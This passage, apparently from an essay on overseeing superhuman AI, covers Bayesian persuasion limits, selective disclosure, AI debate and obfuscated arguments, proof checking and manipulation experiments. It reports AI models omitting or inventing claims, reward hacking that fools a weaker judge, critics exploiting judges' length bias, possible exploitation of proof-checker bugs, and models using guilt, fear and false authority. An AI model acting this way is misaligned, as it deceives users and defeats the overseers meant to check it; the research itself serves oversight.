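|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Negative | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

A positive result is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so a positive result makes them even, which is just enough for a conviction because the model assumes that the judge convicts in a tie. She therefore convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, even though she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the test to get as many convictions as possible.

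The prosecutor can't design a test that wins more convictions. If the test came back positive for one more innocent defendant, a positive result would mean less than a 50 percent chance of guilt, and the judge would acquit everyone. If it came back negative for a guilty defendant, the prosecutor would lose a conviction he could have won.

The prosecutor's test doesn't make the judge any more accurate. With no investigation, she acquits everyone and is right in 70 cases. With the test, she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. Her 30 mistakes are now convictions of innocent people instead of acquittals of guilty ones.

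Disclosure rules don't solve the problem. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. The prosecutor in the example can comply fully, because he made his selection when he chose which test to run.

The prosecutor's gain depends on the judge having to give a yes-or-no verdict. If his reward rose in proportion to the probability she assigned to guilt, no choice of test would help him, because that probability would always average 30 percent across the possible results.

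### The most that a persuader can achieve

For a listener who reasons correctly, the average posterior always equals the prior, because evidence can sort the defendants into groups but can't change how many are guilty. In the example, 60 percent of defendants end up with a 50 percent probability of guilt and 40 percent end up with zero, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior.

This gives a general limit. Let *p* be the prior, *t* the threshold at which the listener is persuaded, and *q* the chance that she reaches it. When she is persuaded, her posterior is at least *t*. When she isn't, it is at least zero. So:

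p = average posterior ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0

q ≤ p / t

The chance of persuasion can't exceed the prior divided by the threshold. For the prosecutor, this limit is 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent, and his test reaches it. The limit matters only when the prior is below the threshold, since otherwise the listener already agrees.

Now suppose a judge gives a claim a 1 percent chance of being true and accepts it only at 99 percent. The limit is 0.01 / 0.99, or about 1.01 percent. Out of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true, and she would accept at most 101. A perfectly honest persuader would have convinced her of the 100 true ones anyway, so choosing which evidence to show gains at most about one extra acceptance.

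If the claim is false, the chance of persuading her is at most the prior odds divided by the threshold odds, which here is 1/99 divided by 99, or one in 9,801. A system that put thousands of false claims to her might still get one accepted.

The derivation doesn't depend on the persuader's intelligence, so the limit would apply to a superintelligence too. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication with the same rational listener can gain the persuader more than designing her evidence this way.

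### How the limit fails

The listener has to know how the persuader produced the evidence. Suppose the judge with the 1 percent prior doesn't know this. To move from odds of 1:99 to 99:1, she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 9,801. Fourteen independent facts with a likelihood ratio of 2 each are enough, since 2^14 is 16,384.

Suppose the claim is false and the persuader has a hundred true facts, each of which had a one-in-three chance of favouring the claim anyway. About 33 of them will favour it, and he shows the judge fourteen of those. If she assumes they are the only facts he had, she ends up 99.4 percent sure of the false claim. He could do this more than 99.9 percent of the time, whereas the limit was one success in 9,801.

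People seem to be vulnerable to this. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, an unrestricted GPT-4o moved average belief towards whichever side it argued for. The researchers had chosen the AI's side, so its choice of side was no evidence about the theory. Listeners who knew this and allowed for it perfectly would have believed the theory more after some conversations and less after others, with no change on average. But the participants had no easy way to know that the side was assigned, and the AI was also free to lie to them.

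The listener also has to reason correctly. If the judge in the prosecutor's example mistook a copy of the test report for a second, independent test, the prosecutor could use a test that was positive for about 65 percent of innocent defendants, and the judge would convict about 76 people instead of 60. A more basic difficulty is that she needs a sensible prior over everything that might be true. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a forum post that applies the theory to persuasive AI, Tadepalli expects that defining the possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most real cases.

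The limit also depends on the judge's threshold staying fixed. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule out bribes and anything else that changes the listener's stakes. But if the prosecutor could convince the judge that freeing a guilty person was much worse than convicting an innocent one, her threshold might fall from 50 to 30 percent. She would then convict all 100 defendants without seeing any evidence.

### When silence gives the persuader away

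The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, under some conditions, a persuader can't gain by withholding facts. Suppose a seller knows the quality of his product, on a scale from 0 to 100, and has a certificate to prove it. He can hide the certificate but can't forge one.

If buyers assumed that a silent seller's product was average, at 50, every seller above 50 would show his certificate. The silent ones would then average 25, so buyers would lower their estimate, and everyone above 25 would want to show his. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by showing theirs. Economists call this unravelling. It also works against vague statements, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) allows as long as they include the true value. A sceptical buyer who hears "at least 40" will assume 40.

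Unravelling fails if the persuader might have nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. When the result is bad, he can keep quiet, and buyers can't tell him apart from a seller who got no result. Suppose half of all products are good and the test is inconclusive one time in five. Out of 100 sellers, 60 will be silent and 10 of those will have a good product, so a buyer should put the chance that a silent seller's product is good at 17 percent. If the test is inconclusive four times in five, that chance is 44 percent, not far below the 50 percent she started with.

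Disclosure costs can have a similar effect, but only if they are large. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), full disclosure remains possible unless some people would be better off being taken for the worst case than paying to prove otherwise. Even when full disclosure is possible, the same situation can have other stable outcomes in which some people stay quiet.

Real listeners are often not suspicious enough about withheld information. In a simple disclosure game run by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*), informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback. AI companies may have little incentive to correct this. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that companies can win more users with flattery and cues of trustworthiness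 than with information that makes an AI's output easier to check.

These models assume that the judge knows what the persuader could have disclosed, which matters even more when she faces a far more capable system. A car buyer notices a missing safety rating because she knows safety ratings exist, but a judge may have no idea which study or consideration a superintelligence has left out. She is in a better position if she can ask a specific question that the system clearly knows how to answer, because then a refusal is informative.

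### Explaining facts that the listener already has

A persuader can still mislead a listener who has all the facts by telling her what they mean. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who supply no new data and instead offer a model, meaning an account of how the data came about. The listener adopts the model if it makes the data more probable than her own account does.

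Their example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to know the chance that the sixth will succeed. She initially considers every success rate equally likely, and assumes that the rate is the same for every company. With three successes in five attempts, her estimate is (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57 percent. The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. That gives (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 percent.

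Suppose his story is false and the success rate never changed. The story still fits the data better than the investor's own model. The probability of this exact sequence is 1/60 (1.7 percent) under her model and 1/12 (8.3 percent) under his, because two failures followed by three successes is much less surprising if the success rate changed in between. So she adopts his model, even though hers was correct.

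This result assumes a fairly naive investor, who has no view beforehand of how likely such a change was and doesn't allow for the entrepreneur having picked the turning point after seeing the results. If she had initially given a change at that point a 10 percent chance, the fivefold better fit would raise it to 36 percent, and averaging the two models would give a forecast of about 65 percent. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main conclusions still hold when listeners are more sceptical of biased persuaders or average over models, though such listeners are harder to mislead.

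The need to fit the data does limit the persuader. In another of their examples, a broker wants a client to invest in a fund that had a high return last year. The client thinks that 20 percent of funds are good, and will invest if he becomes at least 50 percent sure that this one is. He believes that 75 percent of good funds and 25 percent of bad ones have a high return in a given year. On that view, a high return has a probability of 35 percent, and seeing one makes him 43 percent sure that the fund is good. If the broker claims that only good funds have high returns, the probability of a high return is at most 20 percent. This fits last year's result less well than the client's own view, so he rejects the claim. The most favourable story he would accept is that all good funds and about 19 percent of bad ones have high returns. That story also gives a high return a probability of 35 percent,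 but it makes him 57 percent sure that the fund is good, so he invests.

The 57 percent is the prior divided by the probability of the data under his own model, 0.20 / 0.35. No story that passes his test can raise his belief above that. This limit resembles the one on Bayesian persuasion, but it gives much less protection, because any detailed set of data is improbable under any honest model. The entrepreneur's five results had a probability of 1.7 percent. If a listener would consider any story about data that improbable, a persuader could raise her belief in something from 1 percent to 60 percent, and a few more results would raise the ceiling to 100 percent.

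Hearing someone offer the true explanation doesn't always help either. In very random data, such as stock prices, a false pattern will often fit better than the truth. When persuaders compete, each has to offer a story that fits the data extremely well. A story that makes the data unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change her mind, so she may learn almost nothing from informative data.

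A persuader can also combine new facts with a new explanation. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) studies persuaders who choose which additional variables to reveal to change a listener's beliefs about what causes what. They can sometimes lead a naive listener to mistake an effect for its cause, but not if the data she already has settle the direction of causation.

### AI systems as persuaders and listeners

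Researchers have started to test AI models in these settings, mostly with other AI models as listeners. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had models argue for claims drawn from online debates and similar sources, and measured how far the arguments shifted a small Llama model's position on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1 shifted it by 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 points over three rounds, while GPT-4o shifted it by 0.06 points with one message and 0.62 over three rounds. Training a much smaller model by trial and error raised its three-round effect from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and made it more persuasive to listeners it hadn't trained against.

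These models are old, and the listeners were far from the theory's ideal. If a listener allowed correctly for the persuader's aim and her stance changed in proportion to her beliefs, the average shift would be about zero. The same DeepSeek model moved a Mistral listener by 1.81 points over three rounds. So the results are better evidence that AI can exploit imperfect listeners than that it has learned to design evidence optimally.

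Bayesian persuasion may also be the wrong model for an AI adviser. It assumes that the persuader commits to a way of producing evidence before seeing the result, as a drug company does when it registers a trial. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) points out that AI advisers usually see the relevant information first and can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders could verify. The paper uses an older theory called cheap talk, in which the adviser can send any message without penalty and nobody can check it. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener's estimate to be a little too high. If he wants it 0.01 too high, he can credibly tell her which of at most seven ranges the number is in. If he wants it 0.12 too high, he can only tell her whether the number is above or below 0.26, because she would expect him to shade anything more precise. *Make an Offer They Can't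 Refuse* (2025) instead has the AI persuader explain in the conversation how it chooses what to reveal. That could help a listener interpret its evidence, but only if she has reason to believe the explanation.

Most real cases mix claims that someone can check with claims that nobody can. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies this mix through a game in which five leading AI models played both sender and receiver in simulated hiring, insurance claims and used-car sales. Each claim lowered the sender's score, and a lie exposed by a reliable check lowered it further. The receiver had a limited budget for checking. In one illustration, a sender reports a genuine lab test and leaves out the patient's risk factors. The receiver notices the gap but draws the wrong inference and rates the insurance claim too favourably.

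Models that did well as senders were often weak receivers, and vice versa. Senders switched between inventing, exaggerating and omitting things depending on how much could be checked. Receivers improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave them a written summary of the strategies that had worked best in earlier games, which suggests they were weak partly because they had little experience with how senders choose what to say.

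## Arguments too long or intricate for the judge to check

A listener can have all the relevant facts and still be unable to tell whether a conclusion follows from them. The argument may be too long to read in the time she has, or its steps may require expertise she lacks. An ordinary listener can leave the question undecided, but a judge has to accept or reject the conclusion anyway.

The judge's best hope is that checking an argument is often much easier than making one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. If all of a superintelligence's arguments were like finished sudokus, the judge could safely rule on them no matter how much cleverer it was than her.

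### Proofs that a program can check

Formal proofs come closest to this ideal. Every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a fairly simple program can check the whole proof. The result doesn't depend on whether the author is honest, hostile or far more capable than any human.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take more than five years without a break. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one program checked it in under 28 minutes. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of formal mathematics, expressed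 full confidence in it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

That confidence depends partly on the checker. Lean accepts a proof only if a small component called the kernel accepts it, so a bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that there was a short burst of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent asked for a difficult proof might look for a bug to exploit instead. Breitner hadn't seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to.

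The Lean community therefore ran the Riemann proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them. Two of the checkers, including Breitner's, come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so any malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

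Even a perfect checker would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. This was unusually easy for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already examined a formal version in the Lean library Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it 16 months before the proof appeared. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

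In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. Anthropic used AI models, not a mechanical check, to compare its Lean proof with the printed version. A judge who hears only that "Lean verified the proof" can't tell how closely the verified theorem matches the announced one.

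Outside mathematics, stating the claim formally is usually the hardest part. Nobody has a formal definition of "this drug is safe for children", and even with one, the premises would have to come from trials that a proof checker can't inspect. A proof checker also can't settle an argument about values.

### Questioning a prover that nobody trusts

A judge doesn't always need to see a whole proof. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the idea of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited abilities questions a prover whose abilities may be unlimited. The verifier relies mainly on randomness to check the prover's claims.

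Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to her, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again, and asks whether she swapped them. The prover can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, the prover can only guess and will be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

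Computer scientists call this property soundness, meaning that the verifier will rarely accept a falsehood, whatever the prover does. Soundness here doesn't depend on how clever the prover is, because no prover can deduce the result of a coin toss it didn't see. But the judge has to keep the toss hidden, which might be harder than it sounds against a superintelligence. A useful procedure also needs completeness, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of the truth.

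Interactive proofs can check far more than claims about coloured balls, but the most powerful general methods turn the claim into algebra. This is possible for a computation, but not for an argument in which some steps are human judgements, such as whether a witness is believable.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method in which a human judges a debate between two equally capable AI systems. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and that system wins while the other loses.

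"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Like opposing advocates in court, each debater has a reason to mention whatever the other left out, so the judge didn't have to think of passports herself.

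The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether the claim holds in any particular setting, but they also give a mathematical reason to hope it does.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The answer is 78,498, but Alice says 78,500. She must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. These have to add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half and give counts in the same way, and so on. After 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of a million. If Alice had told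 the truth from the start, Bob could never have pointed to a false half.

To see how far this could go in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient computer program. The questions the program can settle depend on the help it gets.

| Help the judge gets | Questions the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can work out quickly | P |
| One adviser | Those with evidence for "yes" that it can check quickly | NP |
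| Two debaters, one turn each | Those where Alice has a statement that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| Two debaters, many turns | Those a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

In the case with one turn each, Alice wins question *q* if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

which means that there is some statement *x* after which the judge *H* decides for Alice, whatever reply *y* Bob makes. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. PSPACE contains every formula of this kind, as well as problems such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

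The judge may need to read very little of a long argument. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out an entire computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge can decide the debate by reading 23 bits, of which 20 identify the step Bob means and three give that step's result and its two inputs.

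These results assume all-powerful debaters and a judge who is reliable on the small question at the end. Irving and colleagues call the results analogies and don't expect real AI systems to reach the theoretical limit. In their much more modest first experiment, two AI agents argued over which digit a handwritten image showed by revealing pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent. The agents could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them.

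### Errors that neither debater can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was wrong, but Barnes and Christiano found in *Debate update* (2020) that a real opponent often wouldn't. They had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and kept improving the rules as the dishonest debaters found new tricks. To deal with ambiguity, for example, they proposed saving a copy of an AI debater each time it made a statement. If the debater later claimed to have meant something else, the opponent could question the copy, which would have no information about the later debate.

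They couldn't find a rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a serious error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate with reasonable effort. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong, and the dishonest debater may not know which step it is either.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but to know which, the honest debater would have to go a long way towards finding the factors, which is much harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone in practice, because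 the dishonest argument looks so different from an honest one. They were worried because they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and those looked much like honest arguments.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, the conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. If the judge checks ten at random, she has a 1 percent chance of finding the false one. She would have to check 500 to have an even chance.

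She learns almost nothing from finding no error. A sound argument always passes the ten checks, and the flawed one passes 99 percent of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. If she was 50 percent confident that the argument was sound before checking, she should be 50.25 percent confident afterward. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

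Checking all 1,000 steps wouldn't necessarily help either. A judge who was right about each step 99.9 percent of the time would wrongly reject at least one step of a sound argument 63 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano found that in some of their debates, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure about a single small claim to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

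Random checks work much better if the conclusion would still hold with some steps wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps must be false for the conclusion to be wrong, ten random checks of an argument with a wrong conclusion would find a false step about 65 percent of the time, and 50 checks would find one more than 99 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough for someone to find a single error. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

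This is partly because experts often don't reason in steps that outsiders can follow. A doctor may be rightly 90 percent confident in a diagnosis because she has seen hundreds of similar patients, but might find it very hard to write an argument that a layperson could verify line by line. An AI system could have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation that is short for an AI can be too long for it to feasibly write out in human-readable form.

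### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest opponent doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim, says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right, and breaks that sub-claim down in the same way. A human judges the last sub-claim. Alice scores points at the start if Bob's estimate of the whole claim agrees with her answer, and after that only by correctly identifying his mistakes.

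Suppose an obfuscated argument has ten sub-claims, one of which is false. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. He can still say that the overall claim is false, because it requires all ten to be true. Now suppose Alice picks one sub-claim and says that his 90 percent is too low, and the judge settles it straight away. She gains 10 points if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 90 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, since she doesn't know where the error is either.

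Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that work about this well, on average over many questions, using not much more computing power than Alice. The computing power he needs rises exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each round, so each round can have only a few.

The procedure's main drawback is that it also rejects some good arguments, because it requires an honest argument to be stable. This means that if each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for some fairly small number ρ. Suppose a drug's supporters say that two thirds of all studies favour it. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true, ρ is 1,000. Even if each step has only a 0.1 percent chance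 of being wrong, the conclusion could be certain to fail, because there might always be exactly one false step, equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

The procedure makes the judge reject a long, delicate argument, even if it is sound, rather than giving her a way to verify it. Rejecting a sound argument is the safer mistake if a false conclusion would be dangerous, but it could mean turning down correct advice. An honest Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim that might come up, and the human must be right about the last one. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which shows how hard checking can be. Three researchers who are now among its authors found and fixed the error.

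*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler version in which Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too fragile or picks a sub-claim to examine. If Alice says that two thirds of studies support her and she is lying about having a majority, at least a quarter of the studies she counts must be wrong or misdescribed. One random pick therefore catches her at least 25 percent of the time, and ten independent picks catch her at least 94 percent of the time. If she claims only 50 studies out of 99, a single bad one could overturn her majority, so Bob can win by showing that her argument is too fragile. Unlike the earlier guarantee, which holds only on average, this one holds for each question.

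Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The number of queries needed to find a false sub-claim grows roughly as ρ^d, where *d* is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, the argument based on two thirds of the studies needs about 64 queries, and the one based on 50 out of 99 needs about 125,000.

Nobody knows how to check a long or intricate argument that depends on human judgement and would fail if one step were wrong. A formal proof also fails if any step is wrong, but a machine can check every line. A large body of evidence can survive a few mistakes, even if it depends on human judgement throughout.

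### How well debate works with real judges

Early experiments mostly used a reading test in which the debaters could see a story and the judge couldn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that human judges did better when human debaters argued and quoted from the story. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debate between AI models helped too. But the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found weak and inconsistent benefits on tasks where the judge could see all the material. Some of the earlier gains probably came from debaters showing judges passages the judges hadn't seen, which is useful but doesn't show that debate exposes bad reasoning.

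Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles where the judge could see everything. A stronger AI model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher out of 100 with the critic than when it heard only the proposer defend its answer, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

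The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the condition is plausible, and it suggests that a judge still needs to do some checking herself.

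*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave human judges a harder task. The 507 participants answered two-option questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others questioned a single copy that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. The researchers also tested AI judges.

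| Judge and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate helped people, but 57.6 percent accuracy isn't much to rely on when guessing would get 50 percent. People who read a debate were also less accurate at the start than those with a single adviser. Their final accuracy was only about 9 points higher, and with roughly a hundred people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The improvement among people who read a debate is better evidence because it was statistically significant.

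Judges' confidence was somewhat informative. Of the judgements people made after reading a debate, the 28 percent made with at least 85 percent confidence were right 75 percent of the time. A laboratory could act only on confident verdicts, but this would leave most questions undecided.

AI judges would be cheaper than human judges, but they may not be safer. Gemma's decline was statistically significant, though Claude Sonnet 4's wasn't. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about each topic, debate reduced its accuracy further, from 13 to 8 percent.

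None of these judges faced anything like a superintelligence. Elasky and colleagues cite 2025 work by Engels and colleagues comparing several ways for weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

### Training on approval can make errors more convincing

The AI systems in the experiments above hadn't been trained against the particular judge they faced, but AI companies do train their models on judges' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. If the raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is well presented, training rewards the presentation. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of training can favour convincing but factually flawed answers. This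 can happen without the company wanting a deceptive model or the model intending to deceive.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, later measured a similar effect with an AI judge and tested whether debate prevents it. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided whether each answer looked right. The researchers knew the correct answers but kept them out of the training, so they could see when the judge was fooled.

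Without a critic, the model first improved and then got worse, while the judge's approval kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize answers, and as critic it earned more reward the less the judge approved of the answer. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its gains.

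| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The difference in peak accuracy is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because on a task with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training. A weaker judge was fooled sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

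The critic could also fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues solved the problem by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think training with debate will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the rules restrain it. Human listeners in the political persuasion experiments were likewise more persuaded by messages packed with claims.

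Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, did have this problem. Its model became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic limited to 150 words may also lack room to explain a real error clearly, especially a subtle one in a long argument.

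## Emotion, attachment and trust

A judge who can't check an argument has to rely partly on her trust in its source, and a persuader can influence that trust directly. He can also influence how she feels about the conclusion, about him, or about herself. Feelings have a legitimate place in her reasoning. Fear of a real fire gets people out of a building, and someone who has hurt a friend probably should feel guilty. Feelings become a problem when they don't fit the facts or when they end her deliberation too early.

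### What each tactic does to deliberation

Several research teams have published lists of manipulative tactics to look for in AI conversations, and the lists overlap considerably. Akbulut and colleagues use eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, sort 15 into three families: distorting information, exploiting emotions, and strategic ploys such as pretending to concede a point. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, identify six that companion apps use when someone tries to leave.

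| Tactic | Likely effect on deliberation |
|---|---|
| Guilt | Replaces "is this right?" with "am I a bad person?" |
| Fear | Fixes attention on one bad outcome and away from how probable it is |
| False urgency | Removes the time to check a claim or ask somebody else |
| Flattery | Makes agreement pleasant and hides objections |
| Sympathy for the speaker | Makes disagreement feel like hurting someone |
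| Dependence | Makes it costly to disagree or leave |
| False authority | Gives the listener a reason to stop checking |
| Invented social pressure | Misinforms her about what others think, and makes dissent embarrassing |

False authority and invented social pressure differ from the rest because they imitate good evidence. Suppose an undecided listener hears an opinion from someone who claims to be a specialist. If the speaker is a specialist, and specialists are right about such questions 90 percent of the time, she should become 90 percent confident in the opinion. If the speaker is only guessing, she should stay at 50 percent. Even if she reasons faultlessly, she can't tell from the opinion alone whether the speaker is a specialist or is guessing.

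Akbulut and colleagues' list also includes tactics aimed at the listener's other sources of information. A persuader can cast doubt on the people and institutions around her, malign a rival group, or make her distrust her own memory. If this works, she has fewer ways to find out that the persuader is wrong.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues tested whether such tactics work. Participants in Britain, the United States and India each gave their view of a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious health supplements.

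About a third of the participants read information cards that favoured one side. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In half of these chats, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, it had the same goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The table shows the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the persuader's.

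| Domain | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues counted tactics only in the policy conversations. The model told to manipulate used at least one of the eight tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the other version. The higher rate made no detectable difference to how many people changed sides or how many agreed to sign a petition. This result is the main basis for their conclusion that the frequency of tactics doesn't reliably predict their success.

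Health was an exception: the instruction to manipulate clearly helped there. But without that instruction, the model did no better than the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and not very knowledgeable about health, possibly because of its safeguards on medical topics.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. None of the tactics correlated with whether people signed or donated. These are only correlations, and the model may have turned to guilt after gentler methods had failed. The counts of tactics are also uncertain, because an AI model made them and was only 57 percent accurate on a set of deliberately difficult examples.

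### A hidden goal may matter more than psychological tactics

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, found something similar with 233 participants. Each participant considered hypothetical scenarios about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One group had a neutral AI assistant, a second had an assistant that secretly steered them towards a harmful option, and a third had an assistant with the same goal and a set of established psychological tactics.

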